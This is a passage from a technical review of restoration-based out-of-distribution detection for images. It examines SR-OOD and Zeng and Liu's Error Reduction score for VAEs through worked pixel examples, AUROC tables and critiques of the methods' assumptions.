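To score a new image, the detector erodes it, restores it and measures the LPIPS distance between the restoration and the original. A large distance marks the image as unfamiliar. The score does not use squared error, although the training loss included it.

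Sun and colleagues chose the erosion to use in testing by its AUROC on a validation set. Calculating AUROC requires unfamiliar images. Ren and colleagues had also used unfamiliar images to choose the amount of damage for their background model.

### Three hypotheses, each with exceptions

The case for restoration combines three hypotheses. The first is that a generator trained on familiar images can produce only images of that kind. The second is that a network trained to copy can learn a map that works on any image. The third is that removing information keeps the network from learning such a map, because it has to fill the gaps with what it learned from familiar images. The support comes from examples, not proofs, and all three hypotheses have exceptions.

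Sun and colleagues set aside a known exception to the hypothesis about generators. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) searched a StyleGAN trained only on human faces for the styles that best reproduced a given picture. They found recognisable versions of cats, dogs, cars and paintings. They guessed that the early layers still produce something like a face and the later layers cover it. The quality of the copies varied, with a final loss of 0.31 for faces, 0.75 for cats, 1.39 for cars and 3.53 for paintings (in units of 100,000).

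This exception matters because pixel2style2pixel uses the same flexible set of styles, with a separate list for each layer. But Abdal and colleagues ran a long search for the styles that best reproduced each picture, while SR-OOD's encoder, trained on familiar images, estimates them in a single pass. The generator may therefore be able to draw a house number even when the encoder doesn't produce the right styles for it. Xiao and colleagues' Likelihood Regret relies on a similar gap between the code an encoder produces and the best code available.

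When You and colleagues trained their networks on 15 categories, the networks drifted towards the identity map, which copies the input, but training on one category at a time did not cause the same drop in detection. The danger of copying is also less obvious in SR-OOD, whose generator never receives the input's pixels.

The benefit of removing information depends on what is removed. Ye, Huang and colleagues had already tried restoration in 2019, in *Attribute Restoration Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They treated one CIFAR-10 category at a time as familiar and the other nine as unfamiliar, and scored each image by the pixel differences between the restoration and the original. Copying gave an average AUROC of about 59 per cent, and restoring shrunken images gave 57.8. Restoring the colour of greyed images gave 65.6, turning rotated images upright gave 82.2, and doing both gave 86.6.

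Ye and colleagues argue that the missing information should be closely tied to what the object is. A network needs to recognise a car to determine which way up the car should be. Sharpening the edges in a shrunken image may take much less knowledge, and the edges of a truck and a ship look similar. Their network also had direct connections from the encoder to the decoder, which could have helped it restore fine detail in any image.

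Shrinking the images caused large changes in both directions, which the average does not show. With aeroplanes as the familiar category, the AUROC rose from 57.1 to 72.8, but with trucks it fell from 48.6 to 31.9. Aeroplanes often appear against plain sky, and trucks have more edges, so a pixel-based score may have measured how much detail the images contained more than how familiar they were.

Sun and colleagues also borrow an inequality to explain why unfamiliar images should have large errors. It appears in Osada, Takahashi and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, which applies it to normalizing flows, the family of reversible networks that includes Glow. Because of rounding, a flow f and its inverse f⁻¹ do not recover an image exactly. With small rounding errors δz in the code and δx in the image, the reconstruction error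 satisfies

‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖ ≤ Lip(f⁻¹) ‖δz‖ + ‖δx‖

The Lipschitz constant, Lip(f⁻¹), is the largest factor by which a small change in the code can be magnified in the image. Osada and colleagues expect it to be large near the edge of the region that familiar images occupy, which would make rounding errors grow there.

This is an upper limit, so it cannot show that the error on an unfamiliar image is large. An error of 0.1 satisfies the inequality whether the right-hand side is 1 or 100. SR-OOD's network is also not reversible because it discards information, and its errors come mainly from what it fails to restore, not from rounding. Osada and colleagues avoided VAEs partly because nothing guarantees that their argument applies to a model that isn't trained to be reversible.

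### Results on photographs, faces and Pokemon

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for two of the unfamiliar sets. The others included iSUN (photographs of scenes, like LSUN) and Texture (close-ups of patterned surfaces).

| Unfamiliar set | Copying | Inpainting | Super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 69.97 | 86.37 | 94.59 |
| LSUN | 74.83 | 74.26 | 95.96 |

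Super-resolution beat copying by more than 20 points on both sets. The LSUN result is striking because no score in Xiao and colleagues' comparison had exceeded 69.1 per cent on that set. But LSUN results depend heavily on which scenes a test includes. When Osada and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder on CIFAR-10, its reconstruction error had an AUROC of 87.01 against LSUN's living rooms and only 7.83 against its towers.

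Inpainting helped with house numbers and made almost no difference on LSUN. This may be because covering part of an image leaves the rest untouched, so the network can still copy it, whereas shrinking removes detail everywhere. Sun and colleagues also tried different mask positions, which had a negligible effect.

Super-resolution did worse than plain copying in one test, where the familiar images were CelebA faces and the unfamiliar ones were the same kind of faces turned upside down. It scored 90.16, the lowest of the three methods. On a set of Pokemon pictures, copying did as well as restoration. If copying always led to something like the identity map, it should have failed in these tests too.

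The generator probably explains the result for faces. A StyleGAN trained on upright faces is poor at drawing them in other positions, even with a separate search for each image. Abdal and colleagues found a loss of 0.60 for a face rotated by 180 degrees, about twice the 0.31 for ordinary faces. Faces are roughly symmetrical, so this rotation looks much like a vertical flip, and the generator would reconstruct an upside-down face badly whether or not the image had been shrunk first.

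### Squared error reverses the ranking of house numbers

Sun and colleagues also compared different distances for the final score. With squared error in place of LPIPS, the AUROC for SVHN fell to 26.92, meaning that the detector scored the house number as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 photograph in about 73% of pairs.

For example, suppose a row of four pixels from a smooth image has brightness 100, 110, 100 and 110, and a row from a detailed image has 20, 200, 40 and 180. Shrinking each row by averaging neighbouring pixels leaves two values of 105 for the smooth row and two of 110 for the detailed one. If the network restores none of the lost detail, the mean squared error is 25 for the smooth row and 6,500 for the detailed row. Even if the network gets halfway from the average to the true value of every pixel in the detailed row, the error is still 1,625, which is 65 times that of the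 unrestored smooth row.

The network improved the detailed image but not the smooth one, yet squared error ranks the smooth image as more familiar. House-number images vary less in their pixel values than CIFAR-10 photographs, a difference that also made likelihood misleading in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments. LPIPS compares patterns such as edges and textures, so a wrongly restored digit can count for more in LPIPS than in squared error.

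LPIPS was therefore essential to the good result on house numbers. It may not be the best choice for other networks, because Zeng and Liu got a different result for LPIPS with their own restoration score.

### How much the pretrained parts contribute

Both the generator and the LPIPS network contain information learned before the encoder's training begins. The outside help is clearer with LPIPS, whose classifier was trained on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs with category labels, many of them showing animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. LPIPS also uses weights fitted to human judgements. A detector with this score therefore benefits from other people's labels, although it needs none for its own training images.

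The labels may not be crucial, since *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* reports that features from networks trained without labels also match human judgements well. Replacing the classifier with such a network, or with one trained only on the familiar images, would show how much SR-OOD depends on ImageNet.

The generator may limit what the network can restore, independently of the erosion. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for images StyleGAN can produce, and that it struggles with faces in unusual positions. This limitation is useful for a detector, which is meant to fail on unfamiliar images. Style mixing could strengthen the effect. If Abdal and colleagues are right that the later layers paint over a face to depict other objects, replacing those layers' styles with random ones would interfere with this process.

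Still, the pretrained parts cannot account for the whole result. The copying and super-resolution versions of SR-OOD both have them, but their AUROCs on house numbers differ by almost 25 points, so shrinking the image clearly made a difference there. It is unclear whether shrinking would help as much without a pretrained generator and LPIPS. Ye and colleagues used neither and found no average benefit from shrinking, although their test, telling CIFAR-10 categories apart, is harder than telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers.

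A more practical problem is that the best erosion depends on the data and the model. Super-resolution beat inpainting by 21.7 points on LSUN but did worse on upside-down faces, and Zeng and Liu later found that the ranking of erosions changes again in a VAE. Without the validation AUROC that Sun and colleagues used as a guide, an operator would have to guess which erosion to use.

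## September 2023 to January 2024: the Error Reduction score, step by step

SR-OOD scores an image by the distance between its restoration and the original. With squared error, smooth images tend to score low because they have little detail to lose. Zeng and Liu (2023) instead measure how much closer the restoration is to the original than the degraded copy was, and call this score Error Reduction (ER). Their paper, *An Efficient Approach to Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, first appeared in September 2023 and was last revised in January 2024.

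Zeng and Liu chose a plain VAE because it is small and trains quickly, which suits devices with limited computing power.

### From a degraded copy to a score

During training, the VAE receives a degraded copy x_lossy of each familiar image and has to produce the original x. The ELBO therefore becomes

E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x_lossy) ‖ p(z) )

The detector then scores a new image in four steps:

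1. Degrade the image x in the same way as in training to get x_lossy.
2. Run x_lossy through the VAE to get the restored image x′.
3. Measure the error of the degraded copy, e(x, x_lossy), and the error of the restored image, e(x, x′).
4. Subtract the second error from the first:

E(x) = e(x, x_lossy) − e(x, x′)

E is positive when the network improved on the degraded copy and negative when it made the copy worse. A high E marks an image as familiar.

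The subtraction reverses the ranking of the smooth and detailed rows of pixels from the earlier example of squared error's bias. The network could not improve the smooth row, so E is 0 for that row. It reduced the detailed row's error from 6,500 to 1,625, so E is 4,875. This ranking is correct if the familiar images are the detailed ones.

Computing the Error Reduction score takes a single pass through the network. Likelihood Regret needs a separate optimisation for each image, which Xiao and colleagues ran for 100 steps.

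Zeng and Liu mainly use cross-entropy for e, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to the true pixel values. The degraded copy has pixel values but no probabilities, so computing its cross-entropy requires a rule for converting values into probabilities. Putting all the probability on the copy's value would make the error infinite wherever that value is wrong.

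Cross-entropy also depends less than squared error on the size of a mistake. If the true value is 255, the squared error is 65,025 for a prediction of 0 and 24,025 for a prediction of 100. Zeng and Liu note that the losses for two such predictions differ less with cross-entropy. The worked examples below use squared error because it is easy to calculate by hand.

### What the decoder stores

Zeng and Liu expect this score to work because they think a VAE stores most of what it learns in the decoder. They base this on an argument in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016), which treats a VAE as a way of sending images in as few bits as possible.

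The sender first transmits a code z, at a cost of −log p(z), and then whatever the code leaves open about the image, at a cost of −log p(x | z). Several codes may describe the image about equally well. The sender's choice among them can carry part of another message, and the receiver can recover it by running the same encoder. Subtracting these recovered bits gives the net cost, which explains the name "bits-back":

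C(x) = E[ log q(z | x) − log p(z) − log p(x | z) ]

Suppose there are eight equally likely codes, so sending one takes 3 bits. If four of them suit the image equally well, the choice among those four carries 2 bits of the other message, and the net length of the code is 1 bit.

C(x) is the negative ELBO, so training a VAE minimises C(x). Chen and colleagues show that its average is at least the entropy of the data (the lowest average any method can reach) plus the mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the ideal one, p(z | x). In practice the encoder is never quite ideal, so using the code adds a little to the average. If the decoder can model some regularity without the code, training favours leaving that regularity out of the code. Zeng and Liu conclude that the decoder holds most of the learned information.

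But this argument applies to decoders powerful enough to work without the code. For example, if images have two pixels that are either both black or both white, with equal probability, encoding them requires at least 1 bit per image. An autoregressive decoder, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, reaches this minimum without a code, using 1 bit for the first pixel and none for the second.

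Zeng and Liu's decoder is factorised, meaning that it predicts each pixel separately once it has the code. If an image has two pixels, either both black or both white, describing it without a code takes 1 bit per pixel, or 2 bits in total. With a one-bit code for "black" or "white", the pixels need no further bits, so the total is 1 bit. The decoder therefore has to use the code. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also closely related, and Chen and colleagues write that VAEs with factorised decoders "autoencode almost exactly".

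Zeng and Liu may still be right in a looser sense. The code describes one image, while the decoder's weights hold the regularities needed to turn any code into an image. In one test, they froze three encoders trained for other tasks and trained only the decoder to restore CIFAR-10 images. The average AUROC was between 0.864 and 0.877, compared with 0.886 when they trained both parts together. The encoder therefore doesn't need to be trained for restoration, but each of these encoders still passed a full code to the decoder, so the test doesn't show that the code carries little information.

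Likelihood Regret works only if the decoder stays fixed, which might look like further support, but Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

### Losing a share of the information

In the second part of their argument, Zeng and Liu suppose that degrading an input image removes a share ε of its information, whether or not the image is familiar. As ε grows, familiar and unfamiliar inputs become more alike. The network then has to rely more on what it learned in training, so it should restore an unfamiliar image in the style of the familiar ones.

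Degrading images from two sources with the same fixed method can never make the sources easier to tell apart, a result known as the data-processing inequality. But the inequality does not imply that every image loses the same share of its information.

More degradation is also not always better. At ε = 1, every image would give the same input and therefore the same output. E would then only compare the original's distance from the degraded copy with its distance from that one fixed output. Zeng and Liu likewise warn that an input with no information cannot be used to restore the original.

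### Three strips of four pixels

This small example shows how E can succeed and fail. Suppose the familiar images are strips of four pixels that alternate between a dark and a bright value, such as (2, 8, 2, 8). The degradation keeps pixels 1 and 3 and copies each to the pixel on its right. The error is the mean squared difference from the original. The restored values are made up for this example.

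| Strip | Degraded copy | Error | Restored | Error | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (2, 8, 2, 8) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 18 | (2, 7, 2, 7) | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| Unfamiliar (2, 2, 8, 8) | (2, 2, 8, 8) | 0 | (2, 7, 8, 8) | 6.25 | −6.25 |
| Unfamiliar (0, 10, 0, 10) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 50 | (0, 6, 0, 6) | 8 | 42 |

The network has learned that a bright pixel follows a dark one, so it restores nearly all of the familiar strip's lost detail. The strip (2, 2, 8, 8) loses nothing when degraded, so no output can improve on the copy and E cannot exceed 0. The network wrongly brightens the second pixel, which makes E negative and correctly ranks this strip as less familiar.

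The strip (0, 10, 0, 10) has the wrong rank. The network restores it less accurately than the familiar strip, with an error of 8 instead of 0.5, but its E is more than twice as high. E cannot exceed e(x, x_lossy), because e(x, x′) cannot be negative. This upper bound is 18 for the familiar strip, 0 for the first unfamiliar strip and 50 for the second. An image that loses a lot when it is degraded can therefore get a high score even if the network restores it only moderately well.

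The two alternating strips differ in contrast. Pixel values lie 5 from their average in (0, 10, 0, 10) and 3 from it in (2, 8, 2, 8). Multiplying the contrast by 5/3 multiplies every squared error by 25/9, so the degraded copy's error rises from 18 to 50. Cross-entropy should reduce this effect, since it depends less on the size of a mistake.

An operator could also flag scores that are too high, which would catch an E of 42 if familiar strips score around 17.5. Serrà and colleagues tried such a two-sided test on likelihoods, measuring how far an image's log-likelihood was from the familiar average. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.845 but lowered it on CelebA from 0.621 to 0.458. ER keeps a one-sided score and adds a correction.

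### The complexity term

The full score is

ER(x) = E(x) + λ( L(x) − L(x_lossy) )

L is the size of the image as a PNG file, and the constant λ sets the weight of the correction. The term in brackets is the drop in file size from the original to its degraded copy. Familiar photographs usually lose a lot of detail when shrunk, so this term adds more to their scores than to those of simple images.

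Zeng and Liu motivate the term with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the image. No method can compute this length in general, but the size of a losslessly compressed file gives an upper limit. L is in bits per value, as in Serrà and colleagues' correction, so a file of 2,112 bytes gives L = 5.5 for a 32 × 32 colour image. Serrà and colleagues leave out the file header, but a header of fixed length would cancel out in ER.

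The strips are too short for a real PNG file, but the number of runs of equal values can stand in for file size. The strip (2, 8, 2, 8) has four runs and its degraded copy has one, a drop of 3. The table also includes another unfamiliar strip, (0, 0, 0, 12). Its degraded copy is (0, 0, 0, 0), the same as for (0, 10, 0, 10), so the network also restores it as (0, 6, 0, 6). This reduces the error from 36 to 18.

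| Strip | E | Drop in runs | ER with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (2, 8, 2, 8) | 17.5 | 3 | 20.5 |
| Unfamiliar (2, 2, 8, 8) | −6.25 | 0 | −6.25 |
| Unfamiliar (0, 0, 0, 12) | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| Unfamiliar (0, 10, 0, 10) | 42 | 3 | 45 |

E alone puts (0, 0, 0, 12) slightly ahead of the familiar strip. The complexity term corrects this for any λ above 0.25, because the unfamiliar strip is simpler and gains less from the term. No value of λ helps with (0, 10, 0, 10), because it has the same pattern as the familiar strip. Both gain the same amount, so the gap stays at 24.5.

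In real images, the term can make the problem worse. Doubling the contrast of a noisy texture quadruples its squared errors and can increase its file size by as much as one bit per value, because the pixel values spread over a wider range. Both changes tend to make the image look more familiar.

*Robust Outlier Detection by De-Biasing VAE Likelihoods* (Chauhan, 2022) treats contrast as a separate source of bias. One possible correction is to stretch every image to the same range of values before scoring it. This would remove the bias, but it would also erase the difference between images that differ only in contrast, such as (2, 8, 2, 8) and (0, 10, 0, 10).

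Another option is to divide the errors instead of subtracting them. The network removes 97% of the degraded copy's error for the familiar strip and 84% for (0, 10, 0, 10), so the share removed ranks them correctly. But if an image loses nothing when degraded, this means dividing by zero.

### How much file size can do alone

The complexity term does not depend on the network, and results from Serrà and colleagues indicate how well it could detect unfamiliar images on its own. They ranked images by PNG size alone, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, and treated larger files as less familiar. In ER, a larger drop in size marks an image as more familiar, so the comparable AUROC is one minus theirs.

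| Unfamiliar set | AUROC if larger files count as familiar |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.997 |
| SVHN | 0.923 |
| CelebA | 0.586 |
| Constant | 1.000 |
| Noise | 0.000 |

ER uses the drop in file size, not the full size, but the two should be similar when the degraded copy compresses well. Zeng and Liu report ER AUROCs of 0.954 on SVHN and 0.621 on CelebA, not far above those for file size alone. They found that the average AUROC was lowest with λ = 0, whichever error measure they used. Much of ER's success with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set may therefore come from the greater complexity of CIFAR-10's photographs.

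The term makes complex images look more familiar, so it hurts detection when the unfamiliar images are the more complex ones. Xiao and colleagues found the same weakness in Serrà and colleagues' correction. With a VAE trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, the PNG correction reduced the plain likelihood's AUROC from 0.982 to 0.524. With Glow, which usually suits the correction better, the corrected score reached only 0.518 on the same pair.

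### Uniform images and noise

The two synthetic sets provide a simple test of the assumption that every image loses the same share ε of its information. Nearest-neighbour shrinking removes no information from a uniform image, so ε is 0. With a scale factor of 4, it keeps one pixel in sixteen of a noise image. The pixels are independent, so the missing ones can't be predicted from those that remain, and ε is 15/16. Photographs lie between these extremes because their missing pixels can be partly predicted from neighbouring ones.

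The complexity term roughly measures this loss, because the drop in file size estimates how much information the degradation removed. Dividing this drop by L(x) gives an estimate of ε. If ε were the same for all images, the term would be a fixed fraction of the file size.

For a uniform image, both e(x, x_lossy) and the drop in file size are zero. ER is then −e(x, x′), which cannot be positive, so the detector can classify the image as unfamiliar as long as familiar images score above zero.

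Noise is harder. Let the pixels be independent with variance σ². Shrinking and enlarging replaces 15 of every 16 pixels with another pixel from the same block. The expected squared difference between two independent values is 2σ², and the remaining pixel has no error. The expected error of the degraded copy is therefore

15/16 × 2σ² = 1.875σ²

A network that outputs the average value everywhere has an expected error of only σ², so E is 0.875σ² even though the network has restored nothing. The degraded copy has a larger error because it contains wrong random values at full contrast, which a flat grey image does not.

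If every pixel value from 0 to 255 is equally likely, σ² is about 5,461. The expected error is about 10,240 for the degraded copy and 5,461 for the grey image, so E is about 4,779. Even an unrelated picture with the right average brightness and a pixel variance of 4,000 would improve on the degraded copy, because its expected error is about 9,461.

A familiar photograph might have a pixel variance of 4,000 and a correlation of 0.9 between each lost pixel and the pixel that replaces it. The degraded copy's error would then be 15/16 × 2 × 4,000 × 0.1 = 750. Perfect restoration would give an E of 750, less than a sixth of the E for noise restored as a flat grey image.

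The complexity term widens the gap. Noise takes about 8 bits per value to store, and its degraded copy could take as little as 0.5, because only one pixel in sixteen is new. Its file size can therefore drop by up to 7.5 bits per value, while a photograph that starts at 5.5 bits can't drop by more than that. With squared error, both parts of the printed formula can make noise look more familiar than a photograph.

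Serrà and colleagues' correction fails on noise in this way when combined with a VAE, but Zeng and Liu report that ER scored a perfect 1 on both the Noise and Constant datasets.

### An open question about the sign

The complexity term alone cannot produce both of these results. Constant images have the smallest drop in file size, noise has the largest, and CIFAR-10 photographs are in between. Adding the term makes noise look too familiar, and subtracting it would do the same for Constant images, so something else has to separate one of the two sets from the photographs.

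Zeng and Liu remark that the complexity term can be left out when E is below 0. This would solve the problem if the VAE restores noise badly enough to make E negative, because noise would then lose the large bonus it gets from that term. But with squared error, the network's output would have to match the noise less closely than an unrelated photograph does. Cross-entropy could behave differently, since it heavily penalises a decoder for giving the true value a low probability. Xiao and colleagues' VAE already separated noise perfectly from CIFAR-10 by its likelihood.

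Zeng and Liu's results with squared error make the question more puzzling. AUROC averaged 0.836 over the seven unfamiliar sets. If noise had scored close to 0, the other six would have had to average about 0.975, which is unlikely because LSUN and CelebA reached only 0.654 and 0.621 with cross-entropy. The detector probably recognised a good share of the noise images with squared error too. The printed formula does not explain this if the network's output for noise resembles a grey image.

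Leaving out the term also creates a jump in the score. If the complexity term is 4, an image with E = 0.1 scores 4.1, while one with E = −0.1 scores −0.1. A familiar image that the network makes slightly worse could therefore cause a false alarm.

The instructions released with Zeng and Liu's code do not explain how the rule was applied. They describe one script that computes the scores, with a setting for λ, and another that computes the AUROC, but they do not state whether high scores mean familiar or unfamiliar, or how to handle negative E. The code is modified from the code for Likelihood Regret, in which high values mean an image is unfamiliar. High values of ER as printed mean an image is familiar, so the program has to reverse either the scores or the labels. Running the code on noise images and recording E and the drop in file size separately would show which part of the score detects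 them.

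## What the tests of Error Reduction found

Zeng and Liu trained VAEs with a code of 100 numbers on two sets of colour photographs, CIFAR-10 at 32 × 32 pixels and CelebA at 128 × 128. They made the degraded copies by nearest-neighbour resizing, with a scale factor of 4 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for CelebA. A factor of 8 keeps one pixel in 64. They averaged the results over five runs.

### Simple images and complex photographs

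With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, ER detected Noise and Constant images perfectly. Its AUROC was 0.987 on MNIST, 0.984 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.954 on SVHN, but only 0.654 on LSUN and 0.621 on CelebA. An AUROC of 0.621 means that ER ranked the CelebA face as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 photograph in about 38% of pairs. Plain likelihood did better on LSUN (0.833) and CelebA (0.676).

ER averages 0.886 over all seven sets, but this figure depends heavily on the choice of sets. ER averages 0.985 on the five easy sets and 0.638 on the two hard ones, LSUN and CelebA. If the easy and hard groups had equal weight, the average would be about 0.81.

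Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, argue that a new score should match or beat likelihood on every unfamiliar set, a property they call incremental effectiveness. Their definition requires the gap between the mean scores of familiar and unfamiliar images to be at least as large as the gap for the log-likelihood. This depends on the units of the score, since doubling every score doubles the gap without changing the ranking. Comparing AUROCs avoids the problem, and it shows that replacing likelihood with ER would improve detection of house numbers but worsen detection of scenes (LSUN) and faces (CelebA).

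Likelihood results for LSUN vary widely between papers. Xiao and colleagues measured 0.494 with their VAE, far below Zeng and Liu's 0.833. Cai and Li (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, got 0.890 with Glow and 0.852 with PixelCNN++. When they subtracted the compressed file size from the negative log-likelihood, the scores fell to 0.213 and 0.640. Their LSUN images are probably harder to compress than CIFAR-10 photographs, so the correction made them look familiar. ER's complexity term would have the same effect on such images, which may be why ER does worse than likelihood on LSUN.

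### Similar accuracy to Likelihood Regret, but much faster

In Zeng and Liu's comparison, Likelihood Regret had an average AUROC of 0.885, 0.001 below ER's. A change of 0.007 on a single set would cancel that difference. With 5,000 images of each kind, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.005 from random sampling. The two averages are therefore effectively equal.

Error Reduction (ER) and Likelihood Regret probably have different strengths. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, Likelihood Regret reached 0.875 on SVHN, 0.691 on LSUN and 0.714 on CelebA. ER's figures are higher on SVHN and lower on the other two sets, but the experiments used different networks and test images.

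ER's clear advantage is speed. Zeng and Liu measured 186.9 images per second for ER and 1.2 for Likelihood Regret. At those rates, scoring 10,000 images takes less than a minute with ER and about 2 hours and 20 minutes with Likelihood Regret.

The exact ratio depends on the hardware and settings. Cai and Li measured 2.6 images per second for the better version of Likelihood Regret, about twice Zeng and Liu's figure. Cai and Li's own method, which like ER needs no optimisation at test time, processed 169.3 images per second. ER is therefore not the only method that gains speed by avoiding optimisation for each image.

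### Faces as the familiar images

With CelebA as the familiar set, ER averaged 0.986 and the next-best method, Cai and Li's frequency-regularized learning (FRL), averaged 0.984. The test setting also comes from Cai and Li, who compared faces with photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist), places and scenes (Places and SUN) and patterned surfaces (Textures).

FRL gives the network an extra channel that contains only the fine detail of the image. To compute it, Cai and Li convert the image to greyscale, blur it and subtract the blurred version from the sharp one. A pixel with brightness 100 whose blurred value is 90 becomes 10, while a pixel in a flat area becomes 0. The network then has to model outlines as well as colours. The score is

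S_F(x) = −log p(x_F) − L(x)

where x_F is the image with its extra channel and L(x) is the PNG file size. A high score marks an image as unfamiliar. Cai and Li wanted to make the model rely less on plain backgrounds. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the extra channel raised the AUROC on noise from 0.167 for the ordinary file-size correction to 0.922.

In January 2024, Zeng and Liu described ER's average as the state of the art without fine-tuning. That claim applies to the methods and image sets they compared. Larger models had already done better on some of these sets. In 2019, Serrà and colleagues reached 0.863 on CelebA using Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, together with a more modern compressor than PNG. But Zeng and Liu's plain VAE is better suited to small devices.

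Later VAE scores did not improve on every result either. Li and colleagues report that *Resultant* scored 0.712 on CelebA, compared with 0.572 for their VAE's likelihood. *Resultant* scored 0.945 on SVHN, 0.993 on random images and 0.801 on Constant images. They used a different VAE and did not include ER in their comparison, so it is not possible to tell from these figures which score is better.

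### Reusing a pretrained autoencoder

If ER worked with any pretrained autoencoder, an operator could download one and use it without further training. Zeng and Liu tested this by feeding degraded images to an ordinary VAE that had learned to copy full images. In another test, they froze pretrained encoders and retrained only the decoders. They took the encoders from an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE with β = 10, and a VAE trained to copy degraded images. The table gives the AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

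| Unfamiliar set | Ordinary VAE, no retraining | Ordinary encoder, new decoder | β-VAE encoder, new decoder | Degraded-image encoder, new decoder | Both parts trained to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.403 | 0.983 | 0.954 | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.556 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| SVHN | 0.505 | 0.946 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| LSUN | 0.679 | 0.617 | 0.556 | 0.623 | 0.654 |
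| CelebA | 0.457 | 0.576 | 0.626 | 0.610 | 0.621 |
| Noise | 0.647 | 0.997 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 0.417 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 1 |
| Average | 0.523 | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.877 | 0.886 |

Without retraining, the average was close to that of guessing. An ordinary VAE is built to reproduce whatever image it receives, even a degraded one. In the earlier example with strips of pixels, degrading the familiar strip (2, 8, 2, 8) turned it into (2, 2, 2, 2). A network that copies this input returns something close to (2, 2, 2, 2), so E is near zero, and extra blurring can make it negative.

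An operator can reuse a pretrained encoder, which lowers average AUROC by about 0.01 to 0.02, but still has to train a decoder on pairs of degraded and original familiar images. The test doesn't show how well ER would work with an encoder trained on a different kind of image.

The ordinary VAE's score of 0.403 on MNIST is also surprising because file size alone separates MNIST from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. The complexity term should therefore have produced a high AUROC even if the network contributed nothing. The term may have been left out for many images, since Zeng and Liu remark that it can be omitted when E is below zero, and a network that has never learned to restore images would often make E negative.

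If so, retraining the decoder could help by making the size of E more informative, or only by raising E above zero often enough for the complexity term to take effect. The second possibility would also fit the results for the three reused encoders. They all scored at least 0.942 on the five sets where ER does well, and at most 0.626 on LSUN and CelebA, where file size is less useful.

### Why LPIPS failed here but worked in SR-OOD

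Zeng and Liu also compared four ways of measuring the errors in ER, again with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

| Error measure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.886 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.855 |
| Mean squared error | 0.836 |
| LPIPS | 0.507 |

The three pixel-based measures gave fairly similar results, but LPIPS was no better than guessing. In *SR-OOD*, LPIPS was far better than squared error at detecting house numbers.

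Zeng and Liu suspect that the small size of the images is the cause. The pretrained network behind LPIPS takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so each pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph is enlarged to 7 × 7 pixels. They point out that, after this enlargement, the VAE's output may not be closer to the original than the degraded copy is. Blur could make this worse, because a VAE tends to smooth edges away, while a nearest-neighbour copy has hard edges, though often in the wrong places. If LPIPS penalises missing edges more heavily than misplaced ones, E will be negative even for familiar images.

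Image size cannot be the whole explanation, because SR-OOD also used CIFAR-10. LPIPS also does not fail with every VAE. In *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025) trained VAEs on several image sets, including CIFAR-10 at 32 × 32 pixels, and found that LPIPS generally detected unfamiliar images better than squared error. One version compressed CIFAR-10 images to 128 numbers, close to the 100 in Zeng and Liu's network. Unlike Zeng and Liu, they used category labels in training and gave the network the full image.

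Training with LPIPS may partly explain the difference. SR-OOD trained its network with a mixture of squared error and LPIPS, while Zeng and Liu trained theirs to give the correct pixel values a high probability. Orglmeister and colleagues tried both squared error and LPIPS as the training loss. Squared error produced blurry reconstructions of both familiar and unfamiliar images, while LPIPS preserved more of the content and usually improved detection. But the LPIPS score could still detect unfamiliar images well after training with squared error, so a VAE's blurry reconstructions do not necessarily make the score useless.

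SR-OOD and Orglmeister and colleagues measure the distance between the original and the network's output. ER also differs from them by subtracting this distance from the distance between the original and the degraded copy. For example, the LPIPS distances might be as follows.

| Image | Degraded copy | Restored image | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

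The restored image's distance alone ranks the two images correctly, because 0.50 is smaller than 0.60. E ranks them incorrectly, because the unfamiliar image's degraded copy was so far from the original that even a poor restoration was an improvement. These invented numbers show how LPIPS could work in SR-OOD and fail in ER. Scoring Zeng and Liu's restored images by their LPIPS distance alone would test this explanation. Repeating the experiment with a VAE trained on LPIPS would test the effect of the training loss.

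### How much the complexity term contributes

Zeng and Liu varied the weight λ of the complexity term from 0 to 2. The average AUROC was lowest at λ = 0 and levelled off at about λ = 0.5 for absolute error, squared error and LPIPS, and at about λ = 1 for cross-entropy.

These values of λ are not directly comparable because the error measures have different units. Multiplying E by ten has the same effect on the ranking as dividing λ by ten. Cross-entropy was the worst measure at λ = 0 but the best in the main comparison. Its advantage therefore depends on how it combines with file size, and is not evidence that it measures restoration better.

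A simple calculation shows why the curves level off. Let D be the drop in file size from an image to its degraded copy. For a familiar image A and an unfamiliar image B, the difference in score is

ER(A) − ER(B) = E(A) − E(B) + λ( D(A) − D(B) )

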